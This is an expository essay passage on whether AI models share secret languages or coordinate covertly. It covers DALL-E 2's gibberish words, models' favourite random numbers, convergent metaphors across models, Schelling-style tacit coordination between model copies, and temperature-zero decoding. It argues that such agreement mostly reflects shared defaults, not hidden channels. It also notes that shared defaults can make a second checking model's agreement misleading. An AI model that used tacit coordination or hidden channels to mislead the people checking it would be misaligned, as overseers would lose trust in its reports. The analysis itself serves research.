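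The same work helps to explain why nonsense so often yields a clear picture. Matsuhira and colleagues experimented with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that also uses CLIP's text encoder. They gave it vectors that lay between those of two ordinary nouns, such as "calf" and "cave", made ten images for each pair, and checked automatically what the images showed. When the vector was exactly halfway, 62% of the pairs produced at least two images that showed both things together. No word corresponds to such a halfway point, but the generator could still make a recognisable picture from it.

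*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found similar behaviour in the image generator Midjourney, which kept returning to the same motifs for some prompts. The paper reports that the motifs survived changes of style but disappeared in longer prompts, much as the bugs did in Hilton's trials. Language models can also follow some text that people find unreadable. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) attributes this to the models filtering out the noise and inferring a meaning from the remaining words.

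Millière showed sample images from his trials but no success rates, and not every word worked on every system. For example, "Farpapmaripterling" produced mushrooms in DALL-E mini, a smaller and quite different generator. The Conversation also reported that removing single characters from the gibberish words seemed to spoil the images in very specific ways. Neither the Latin names nor the model's inability to decline a prompt fully explains this effect.

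### What DALL-E 2 writes when it draws birds

The farmers' picture is little evidence of whether DALL-E 2 writes "Apoploe vesrreaitais" for birds, because the prompt did not mention birds. Daras and Dimakis connected the string with birds only by using it as a prompt. If it had produced dogs, they could just as well have concluded that the farmers were talking about dogs. Showing that DALL-E 2 writes the string for birds would require independent evidence that a picture containing it is about birds, such as a prompt that asks for them.

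"Vicootes" is better evidence, because the prompt did ask for vegetables. The whales' seafood also fits its prompt. Daras and Dimakis mention another case but don't give the string. When they asked for an image of the word "airplane", DALL-E 2 drew gibberish that frequently produced airplanes when they typed it in. In each case, the text drawn for a subject produced images that matched the subject. If this happened more often than it would with unrelated text, the lettering would carry information about the prompt.

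Daras and Dimakis chose which images and which parts of the text to try, and they don't say how many they tried, so nobody knows how often they failed. If a random string had a one in ten chance of producing pictures that somebody could connect with the original prompt, twenty tries would include at least one success about 88% of the time.

The words could also be transcribed in more than one way. Daras and Dimakis describe the whales' text as "at least something close to" what they printed. A summary they put online gives a shorter version, "Wa ch zod rea.", and in one place spells the birds' second word "vesrreaitars".

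The writer Janelle Shane also fed text from DALL-E 2's images back to it as prompts on her blog, AI Weirdness. In *Reading tea leaves*, she asked for a message in the tea leaves at the bottom of a cup and got "Te at Ecnge". When she typed that in, DALL-E 2 produced cups of tea, tea growing in the mountains and a stork. Messages from another attempt produced energy drinks or plates of food. Three strings from a picture of marshmallow cereal shapes produced mostly food. She also tried two labels from a list of mammals. One produced snails, which DALL-E 2 had included in the list, and the other produced pieces of food and grand architecture.

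Shane got food from the cereal prompt's text, but text from a picture of a robot talking about language also led to foods and invertebrates. If nonsense often yields food whatever its source, getting food is weak evidence of where a string came from. Shane also typed in "wltlttf", which an early neural network had produced as the name of a paint colour, and again got a clear and consistent set of pictures, so such a set cannot distinguish DALL-E 2's words from random ones.

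She still guessed that the lettering was not random, and she was probably right. A picture of a pier in Halifax might contain several mangled versions of "Halifax", and her list of mammals contained "Almals" and "Commmals". These are misspellings of words in the prompt. They carry information about it without a private code, just as a child's misspelling carries information about the intended word. "Vicootes" may be another example, since it starts with the "v" of "vegetables" and ends with its "es".

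*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2, suggests that the model may spell badly because CLIP's vectors don't record spelling precisely. The tokenizer also hides the letters, so the model would need to have seen each token written out in training images before it could learn to draw it. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) helps to explain why the letters are often partly right. It found that the part of CLIP that processes images could match a picture of the written word "playground" with a photograph of a playground far better than chance, and could also match nonsense strings with pictures of those strings. A picture with roughly the right letters may therefore fit the prompt better by CLIP's measure than one without them.

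Bach (2022) objected most directly to the writing claim, calling the connection between the birds and DALL-E 2's lettering "spurious" in a Twitter thread on 31 May. He said that the system pieces together letters and parts of letters, which works better for scenes than for spelling, and that it produces different "secret words" every time. Those words are random strings, in his view, and a random string can point to a consistent region of CLIP's space.

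If Bach is right, DALL-E 2 has no word for birds, because a word has to recur when its subject does. But strings that change can still carry information, as with the odd and even numbers in the first section. DALL-E 2 could in principle write a new string for birds each time, and each string could still produce images of birds when used as a prompt.

### The reply and the missing count

Daras and Dimakis made some concessions in the paper, whose first version is dated 1 June 2022, the day after Bach's thread. They thanked people on Twitter for their feedback and used "hidden vocabulary" in the title instead of "secret language", the phrase in their announcement. They also argued that even a few reliable gibberish prompts, however hard to find, make such a system harder to understand and trust.

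That argument is reasonable, but it concerns only the reading claim. The new title weakens the original claim less than it seems to. A vocabulary needs no grammar, so the word "vocabulary" avoids the objection that the strings do not combine reliably into sentences, but it still implies that DALL-E 2 uses the words. The paper still describes the lettering as evidence of a vocabulary that the model "seems to have developed internally". The online summary, which records the paper's publication at a NeurIPS workshop later in 2022, still describes the whales as talking "in the DALLE-2 language". Millière thought that even "hidden vocabulary" might mislead, since most of DALL-E 2's gibberish did not seem reliably tied to any concept.

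A count could settle whether DALL-E 2 writes "Apoploe vesrreaitais" more often in pictures of birds than in other pictures. An experimenter would generate, say, 500 captioned pictures of birds and 500 of other things, with prompts that differ only in the subject. People who had not seen the prompts would transcribe the lettering, and the experimenter would count how often the phrase, or something within an agreed number of letters of it, appeared in each group.

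If the string appeared in 40 of the bird pictures and one of the others, that would be good evidence that DALL-E 2 writes it as a word for birds. A reader who saw the string could be about 98% sure that the picture was of birds. Most bird pictures would still lack the string, so on average a picture's lettering would convey only about 0.035 bits about whether its subject was birds. If the string appeared in neither group, or equally often in both, DALL-E 2 would not be using it as a word for birds, no matter how often it drew birds when prompted with the string.

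Bach observed that the words were always different, though he gave no figures. To allow for this, the experimenter could also type every transcribed string back into DALL-E 2 and ask people who did not know its source whether the result showed birds. Strings from the bird pictures would have to produce birds more often than strings from the other pictures, even after the experimenter removed plain misspellings of words in the prompt. Daras and Dimakis published no such count.

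Leading image generators now produce much less gibberish in short texts. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT latest update* reported that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, partly on its accurate rendering of dense text. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), a paper on a rival model, reported that the OpenAI model got about 90% of words right on a test that asks for two to five separate pieces of English text in one image. Long texts remain harder. In *UltraText Bench* (2026), the open model Qwen-Image-2512 scored 86.5 for English at the easiest of three levels and 42.9 at the hardest, while OpenAI's model scored near the top of the scale at every level. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) found that many generators still blur long passages or add unrequested words.

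## Favourite random numbers

Several researchers have counted how often language models give each number when asked for a random one. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls, and it answered 42 in 78% of them. When they asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 of its calls for a number from 1 to 100. The preference was weaker in OpenAI's later GPT-5.4, which gave 59 different numbers and chose its favourite, 73, only 11% of the time.

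Researchers call this mode collapse, meaning that a model's answers concentrate on a few favourites when many others would do equally well. (In statistics, the mode is the most frequent value.) Random numbers are convenient for studying it because each number should come up equally often over many calls, whereas nobody can say how varied a model's poems ought to be.

### Exact probabilities

Most studies ask a model for a number many times and count the answers. A hundred answers are too few to measure small differences among a hundred numbers, and they don't show whether the model or the sampling program causes the preference. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoided both problems by calculating each number's probability directly from the next-token probabilities, which anyone can read in an open model.

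Ansari calculates the probability of the answer 17 by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that spell it and the probability that the model stops there. Without that last factor, the probability of 1 would include answers such as 17 in any model that writes 17 as a 1 followed by a 7. Many tokenizers also have different tokens for a number with and without a space before it, so Ansari adds the two probabilities. To check the method, Ansari sampled 5,000 answers from one small model. The calculated probability of its favourite number was 0.579, and the observed frequency was 0.587.

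Ansari applied the method to 18 lines of open models, with ranges from 1–5 to 1–100. In 15 lines, both the base model and the instruction-tuned model gave valid numbers often enough to compare. Ansari gave the base models two example requests with answers, and began the tuned models' replies with "Answer: ", so that both would produce a number next.

Ansari's main measure is the total variation distance from a uniform distribution, in which all N numbers are equally likely:

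TV = ½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

The distance from an even distribution is the share of the probability that would have to move to other numbers to make the distribution even. If a model always answers 17 when the range is 1 to 30, then 17 has 29/30 too much probability and each of the other 29 numbers has 1/30 too little. The differences add up to 58/30, and half of that is 0.967, the largest distance possible for this range.

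All 15 models chose numbers less uniformly after tuning. The table shows four of them for the range 1 to 30, with entropies calculated from Ansari's figures.

| Model | Distance from uniform | Favourite (probability) | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b, base | 0.135 | 5 (0.060) | 4.83 |
| gemma-3-4b, tuned | 0.966 | 17 (1.000) | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | 0.445 | 17 (0.178) | 4.07 |
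| Qwen3-1.7B, tuned | 0.960 | 15 (0.993) | 0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base | 0.063 | 19 (0.045) | 4.87 |
| OLMo-2-7B, tuned | 0.520 | 17 (0.190) | 3.74 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, base | 0.145 | 17 (0.057) | 4.82 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, tuned | 0.260 | 17 (0.070) | 4.61 |

Google's gemma-3-4b changed most and SmolLM2-1.7B least. The tuned gemma-3-4b behaves like the imaginary chatbot that gave its user ten 17s. It picks 17 with probability 0.9996, so it would give ten in a row more than 99% of the time.

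The sampling program adds little to the bias. Many programs discard the least probable tokens before they draw. When Ansari kept only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 95%, the distance from uniform typically rose by 0.035 and never by more than 0.082. Raising the temperature also does little to correct the bias. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. It assigned A more than two million times the probability of B. Jang and colleagues estimate that correcting a gap of about this size would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's highest setting is 2.

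Ansari tested only open models with at most 8 billion weights, mainly using one English wording of the request. But other work supports the finding about tuning. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, collected 1,500 numbers from 0 to 10 from the base model Llama-3.1 and from each of four tuned versions of it, in two sizes. By their measure, the tuned versions' answers were at least about ten times as far from uniform as the base model's. The base model already gave 7 most often, though by a much smaller margin than the tuned versions.

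### How tuning narrows the answers

Developers usually tune a model in stages, and the makers of OLMo-2 released a version from each. Jang and colleagues asked every version to imitate five simple distributions, such as a fair coin, and measured the average distance between its answers and the target distributions. The distance grew at every stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and 0.442 after training with rewards for answers that a program could check.

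More training does not have this effect in general. A copy of another base model, Qwen2.5, that was trained on trillions of extra tokens without instructions had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned copy's distance was 0.540. Jang and colleagues also subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned version and added varying amounts of the difference back to the base model. Larger amounts generally made the answers less like the target, and adding 125% made them worse than the released tuned model's.

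Arithmetic may explain part of this. Suppose a scoring system gives the answer 17 a score of 0.51 and every other number 0.50. Making 17 more likely raises the average score, so the model with the highest average always answers 17. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training for the highest average reward is enough to cause this collapse onto one answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that even when people hardly care which of two synonyms a model uses, the best model under the usual method of training on preferences uses one of them nearly every time.

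Human raters may add to this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which raters tended to favour answers to which a base model assigned a high probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct.

Rewards and ratings can't be the whole cause, though. According to its public description, the tuned Mistral-7B model that Jang and colleagues tested was tuned only on example answers, yet its average distance still rose from 0.20 to 0.45. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through tuning and measured how much its answers varied in meaning across 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories. A version trained on the worked reasoning of two other models lost 62% of the base model's variety at the example stage. A version trained on more mixed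 examples lost 38% at that stage and a further 23% at the preference stage. Versions that skipped both stages and had only reward training kept 93% on average.

The loss of variety depends on the training data as well as the method. It is not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training on examples can leave a model's answers more varied than the target.

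None of this explains why one model favours 17 and another 15. Among Ansari's 15 pairs, the probability of 17 rose after tuning in ten and fell in five. Qwen3-1.7B's base model favoured 17, but the tuned model gave it a probability of 0.0004. Tuning apparently concentrates the answers on numbers that can't be predicted from the base model.

The favourite can also change easily. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it never did, and it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Anyone who read 42 as a message would have to explain whether 37 meant the same thing.

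### The human favourite

People have favourite random numbers too. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, whose work Ansari uses for comparison, asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Together with three earlier studies, this gave 1,770 answers, and 28.4% of them were 7. Kubovy and Psotka conjectured that people look for an answer that will seem spontaneous. The endpoints 0 and 1 seem too obvious, and perhaps the midpoint 5 does too. Every other digit except 7 belongs to a familiar series, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 3, 6, 9.

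The models match this account in several respects. Ansari tested most tuned models both with and without the prefilled "Answer: ", which gave 33 usable sets of results for each range. In 28 of them, the favourite from 1 to 10 was 7. Base models gave the endpoints of a range 0.3 to 0.6 times as often as an average number in between, and tuned models almost never gave them. In 27 of the 33 sets for 1 to 100, the models still favoured odd numbers over even ones after Ansari left out the endpoints, the multiples of 5 and each model's favourite. The preference for odd numbers was not consistent for shorter ranges.

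West and Potts found another human habit in the tuned models when they asked for ten numbers from 0 to 10 at once. The tuned models' lists most often had no repeats, and people also avoid repeats when they try to be random. Truly random lists of this kind most often have three repeats, as the base models' lists did.

*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) is the largest survey of models, with 100 calls for each combination of six models, seven languages, three ranges and six temperatures, or 75,600 in total. The models most often chose 3 and 4 from the range 1–5; 5 and 7 from 1–10; and 37, 47 and 73 from 1–100. Coronado-Blázquez concludes that the models simply reproduce human biases.

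The models' favourite numbers did not always match the ones people are said to prefer. In Ansari's data, 17 was the favourite for the range 1 to 20 in only 2 of 33 sets, though people are often said to pick it. The most common favourite was 14, in 12 sets. For 1 to 5, the models' favourite was the middle number, 3, in 30 of the 33 sets, although people supposedly dislike midpoints. However, Coronado-Blázquez cites research in which people also tend towards 3 or 4 in that range.

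Round numbers are harder to judge. Base models chose multiples of 10 between 0.92 and 1.12 times as often as a uniform choice would. Tuned models chose them only 0.12 times as often for 1 to 20, and almost never for 1 to 100. Kubovy and Psotka's account does not include such an aversion, but it may still be human. Coronado-Blázquez cites a YouTube channel's informal survey of 200,000 people, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100. Base models learn mostly from human writing and don't show the aversion, which suggests that tuned models would have to get it from the tuning data.

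Ansari considers that hypothesis natural but says it can't be tested because the tuning data of the measured models are not public. OLMo-2 may be an exception, since Jang and colleagues say its full training pipeline has been released. Someone could search its tuning examples for requests for random numbers and see the answers.

The percentages for people and models also measure different things. The 28.4% is a share of people who each answered once, while GPT-4o's 97% is a share of one model's repeated answers. A group could produce 28.4% even if each person in it would repeat their own number every time, so the human studies don't show that an individual is less repetitive than GPT-4o.

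### A certain 17 and a near-uniform choice

A uniform choice from 30 numbers has about 4.9 bits of entropy, and an answer that is always 17 has none. An output can't convey more bits than its entropy, so the tuned gemma-3-4b could convey at most about 0.005 bits per answer. At that rate, even the best code would need around 200 answers to convey a single yes or no.

The base version's answers have an entropy of 4.83 bits, so they could carry almost as much information as a choice among 30 numbers allows. But they convey nothing in this experiment, just as the imaginary sender conveyed nothing by drawing from all 32 numbers whatever its state. The request, the model's training, its weights and any state it might be said to have are the same whether the answer is 8 or 23, and only the random draw differs. Someone who knew everything about the model and the request would still face 4.83 bits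 of uncertainty about the number, so the mutual information is 4.83 − 4.83 = 0.

The number carries information about the random draw, but nobody chose the draw to communicate anything. If someone chose the draws deliberately, the base version's numbers could carry nearly 5 bits each, while the tuned version's would still carry almost nothing.

A model can also give nearly the same varied answer each time. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lists of 20 numbers from 1 to 5, with each number appearing equally often. The proportions were exactly right, but the numbers came in the same order in all ten lists. Someone who saw one list might think it was random, and would need to see a second to learn that the order was as fixed as the 17s.

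One model, DeepSeek-R1, did produce something that looks like a code. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Coronado-Blázquez prints a long example for the range 1 to 100. At one point the reasoning suggests choosing a number by mood, perhaps 92 for energetic and 17 for calm. A reader who later got a 17 might conclude that the model was calm. But the same text also mentions a shoe size of 8 and last week's lottery ticket, runs through more than 30 numbers, and ends with 43 without settling on a mood. In other examples, the final answer differed from the number chosen in the reasoning.

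### Numbers that depend on the request

Changing the language of the request can change the numbers a model gives. At the highest temperature, Coronado-Blázquez got 7 from Google's Gemini 2.0 in 100% of the English requests for a number from 1 to 10, compared with 92% in Hindi, 80% in Russian, 57% in French, 54% in Spanish and 34% in Japanese. For 1 to 5, Gemini's most common answer in Japanese was 1, an endpoint that the models almost never gave in other languages. Coronado-Blázquez attributes such differences to the training text in each language, but the experiment could not test that.

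These differences carry information about the language of the request. Suppose an observer knows that a request was in English or Japanese, with equal probability, and learns only whether the answer was 7. With the shares above, the observer gains about 0.45 bits about the language. But the user already knows the language because she chose it. If she switches from English to Japanese and the favourite number changes, she learns something about how Gemini responds to Japanese, but has no reason to suspect that anything else about the model changed.

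Smaller changes in wording can matter as much. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six commercial models for six different numbers from 1 to 49, 200 times each. There are nearly 14 million possible tickets, so the chance of even one repeat in 200 fair draws is 1 in 703. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna gave only eight different tickets, and one of them, 7 14 22 31 38 46, came up 101 times. Grok-4.5 gave its most common ticket in 8% of answers when asked for "random numbers" and in 72% when asked for "lottery numbers".

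Żatuchin, who runs a company that sells measurements of AI visibility, could not rule out that some providers had stored earlier answers and reused them. Stored answers would make the repetition even less informative about the model. But they would not produce the jump from 8% to 72% unless they depended on the wording.

GPT-4o's 200 As are the clearest case of an output that depends on the request. When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages and asked for A 30% of the time and B 70%, it answered B in all 200 calls. Each set of answers was as constant as the ten 17s, but because the two sets differed, an observer could tell from a single letter which of the two requests Jang and colleagues had sent. That letter carries one bit of information if both requests were equally likely.

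## One metaphor from many models

A favourite number can come from a quirk in one model's training. It is more surprising when models from different companies give the same answer, and one might suspect that the models have been in contact. In the best-known example, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. They represented the meaning of each answer as a vector and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The 1,250 answers seemed to form two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

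The models also produced matching wording for other requests. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a description of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success.

Jiang and colleagues write that the models converge independently, and they leave the cause open. They use the word "hivemind" but do not claim that the models communicate.

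### One river and many smaller ideas

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, again collecting 50 answers from each. They had a language model read the 750 answers and record what each one compared time to. River appeared in 80.5% of them, sculptor in 18.4%, pickpocket in 16.4% and weaver in 13.6%. The shares total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% used river.

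Jiang and colleagues also shared 2,150 answers from 43 open models, though not the same set as in their picture. River appeared in 90.2% of these answers and weaving in only 3.3%. The river was common across models, but the other answers were scattered among less common ideas and did not form a second cluster.

The two-dimensional picture probably made the answers look simpler than they were. For the 43 open models, it captured only about 18% of the variation among the vectors. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied three clustering methods to fuller versions of their own vectors, they found between 4 and 52 clusters, depending on the method and the topic. Such counts depend heavily on the settings, and some coarse settings produced exactly two clusters from the shared answers. The labels are better evidence because anyone can check them against the text.

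Time was also a favourable example, because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The others included love, food and the Internet.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their division into river and weaver may oversimplify creative expression, and that vector similarity may not capture all the variety in the answers.

### What to compare the agreement with

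Schaeffer and colleagues also criticised the standard Jiang and colleagues used to judge the models' agreement. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. Across 100 open-ended requests, answers to the same request from two different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues compared such figures with the similarity of answers to different requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2.

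That second figure served as the null, the baseline for what the data would look like without the effect, and it was very easy to beat. Two strangers who each write an advertisement for a phone case will use many of the same words, so their texts will resemble each other far more than either resembles an essay on oxygen in the atmosphere.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as a river and a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, by clustering the vectors and by having a language model label the ideas. The median similarity was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labeling, compared with about 0.11 for answers to different requests. Jiang and colleagues had treated similarities above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 32% of the different-idea pairs identified by clustering and 20% of those identified by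 labeling exceeded 0.8.

How striking the agreement looks depends on the baseline. An average similarity of 0.71 between two models is remarkable if the baseline is 0.11, but not if two answers with different ideas typically score 0.70.

Some of the effect remains under the stricter null. Jiang and colleagues found 61.2% of pairs above 0.8, two to three times the share among the different-idea pairs. But that percentage comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it mainly shows mode collapse within each model. The count of river metaphors is better evidence of agreement between models.

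The frequency of the river metaphor should also be compared with a null. Two answers drawn at random would both mention a river about 65% of the time. A fair null would be based on the share of people who would compare time to a river in reply to the same request, since people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. Choosing evenly among the 37 different comparisons in the 750 answers would be a less realistic null, under which two answers would match about 3% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use the results.

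### Models compared with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* compares models with people, though on other requests. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from a collection written by volunteers, with about three human answers to each prompt. They collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open models. The mean similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between those from different models and 0.657 between those from different people.

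The people and the models answered the same prompts, so the prompt alone can't explain the gap of 0.093 between the last two figures. Style might explain some of it. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, and Davey and colleagues tested for an effect of length only in the comparison within models.

The models' answers were more similar to each other than people's answers were in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, where some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text, which lowers the similarity score without making the answers more original.

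One-word answers avoid the problem of measuring similarity, because two words either match or don't. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent each of 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times to 105 models from more than twenty developers. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data, so the excess agreement is real, at least for questions of this kind.

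### Where the shared preferences come from

Two thermometers in the same room agree without communicating because the room's temperature affects both. Language models also have many common causes for similar outputs. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping training text from large web collections, similar network designs, the same basic task of predicting the next token, and overlapping tuning methods. The researchers also give every model the same prompt.

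That list of causes is plausible, but it does not show which one produced the river metaphor. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether the preference exists before tuning. They asked three base models from different developers to complete a sentence that began "Here is a metaphor about time". Llama 3.1 gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's reply might, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85% and Qwen3 did so in 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

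Fortier and colleagues also tuned Llama 3.1 on about a thousand examples. Thirty were metaphors, none of them about time, and the tuned model still favoured one comparison for time. In another run, they added one example comparing time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt this comparison, and its most common answer was a river, at 48%. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich example to change this.

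These results suggest that base models already have such preferences and that tuning mostly strengthens them. Fortier and colleagues tested only metaphors on five topics and tuned only one base model, on far less data than a commercial developer would use. The favourite metaphor also sometimes changed with tuning, as the favourite number did.

Nobody has explained why the river metaphor is the most common. Parikh's results count against the simple explanation that models repeat whatever is most common in their training text. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet carrot made up 92% of the vegetables named. The most common answer was also the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories.

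The wording of the request also matters. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. This shows how much of the agreement depends on the prompt. It does not rule out contact, because models that had agreed on an answer through contact might also respond to such instructions.

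Jiang and colleagues mention that some models may have learned from text written by other models, which would be closer to contact between them. A preference can pass from one model to another this way, as a later section describes. But that transfer would have happened during training, so two models that both answer "river" today need not be exchanging anything.

### How contact would show

Suppose someone asks two models for a metaphor about time without mentioning rivers, and neither model has access to the other's answer. Each picks a river with probability 0.8, a thief with probability 0.1 and a weaver with probability 0.1. Both pick the river 64% of the time. Including the times they both pick the thief or both pick the weaver, they match 66% of the time.

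When A picks the thief, B still picks the river 80% of the time, because B's choice doesn't depend on A's. An observer who already knows how often B picks each metaphor therefore can't predict B's answer any better by seeing A's. If B were copying A, B would pick the thief whenever A did.

| How the models answer | Matches | Bits A's answer gives about B's |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, evenly among 20 metaphors | 5% | 0 |
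| Separately, river 80%, thief 10%, weaver 10% | 66% | 0 |
| Separately, always river | 100% | 0 |
| A picks river 80%, thief 10%, weaver 10%, and B copies A | 100% | 0.92 |

Two models can therefore match often without any contact. Unusual answers are more informative, because if B copies A, it will match A even when A doesn't choose the river. But shared unusual answers can also have a common cause. Parikh found that models from the same family gave some of the same rare answers more often than expected from their general habits, and such models often share much of their training.

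A shared prompt can also make two models' answers vary together. Suppose half the requests are about time and half about doubt, and models A and B both always answer with a river for time and a shadow for doubt. Someone who saw only the answers could always predict B's from A's, and would calculate that each carried 1 bit of information about the other. Once she knew the topic, A's answer would add nothing to her prediction of B's.

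An experimenter could test for contact by keeping the request to B the same and changing the metaphor in A's answer to a thief. If B's answers changed, there would be a channel from A to B. The studies above had no obvious channel between models. Parikh, for instance, sent every request in a fresh conversation.

### Coordination without a channel

Agreement can have effects even when nothing passes between the models. If someone paid A and B whenever their metaphors matched, two models that favoured the river in the proportions above would be paid 66% of the time, compared with 5% for two that chose evenly among 20 metaphors.

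The economist Thomas Schelling described how people can match each other's choices without communicating by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Players who chose at random would win 1% of the time. People often do better because they choose numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100.

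Copies of a model with a strong favourite could do better still. When Jang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a random number in this range, it always answered 47. If two copies chose the same way in the game, they would win nearly every time. Two copies of GPT-4o, which answered 42 in 78% of calls, would win at least 61% of the time. A copy of Claude paired with a copy of GPT-4o would win at most 22% of the time, because their favourites differ.

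Aharon and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions that other researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked only to pick an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did. The models' advantage shrank when the task was to match another player, and people clearly outperformed them on the Nottingham questions. This suggests that the models matched mainly because they shared defaults, while people changed their answers when they had a reason to coordinate.

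More reasoning did not reliably help the models match. The open model GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first option, even though the experimenters had shuffled the list. Models from the same family matched more often than models in a mixed group. A mixed group could do as well as humans or better when the prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to people.

Such coordination can be useful, for example when several drones have to choose a meeting point after losing contact. It can also do harm. If a company uses a second model to check the first, and both have the same mistaken default, the company may take their agreement for confirmation. And gpt-5.6-luna repeated one set of lottery numbers in about half its answers, so if many customers play those numbers, they will have to share any jackpot.

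But shared defaults do not let one copy inform another. Suppose copy A learns which of two doors is safe, copy B does not, and both have to choose a door. If both always choose the left door, they will coordinate, but B will be safe only half the time. B can do better only if something it receives varies with what A has learned.

The copies could follow a more elaborate rule, such as choosing left when the request is in English and right when it is in Japanese. Their choices would then change together, though each copy would be responding to its own request. An onlooker who did not know about the languages might suspect the copies of communicating secretly, but B would still have no information about which door was safe.

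## Identical and nearly identical answers at temperature zero

Two copies of one model give the most similar answers when their tokens aren't chosen at random. Developers who use a model through its programming interface can often arrange this by setting the temperature to zero. In theory, the model then gives the same text every time it responds to the same prompt, and a strange paragraph repeated word for word a thousand times can look more deliberate than any favourite number. However, *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5-series reasoning models don't let users set the temperature.

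### From scores to tokens

A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out how the scores become probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The exponentials are positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

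Suppose someone asks a model for a random number and only three tokens have a realistic chance of being chosen: 17 with a score of 2, 7 with a score of 1, and 23 with a score of 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so 17 has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the probability of 17 rises to 86.7%.

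| Token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 7 | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
| 23 | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

The token 17 would be about 22,000 times as likely as 7 at temperature 0.1. At exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so programs usually take the token with the highest score instead, which is called greedy decoding. If two tokens tie, the program typically takes the one that comes first in the vocabulary.

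With these scores, the same model would produce ten 17s in a row 1.7% of the time at temperature 1, 24% of the time at temperature 0.5, and every time at temperature 0.

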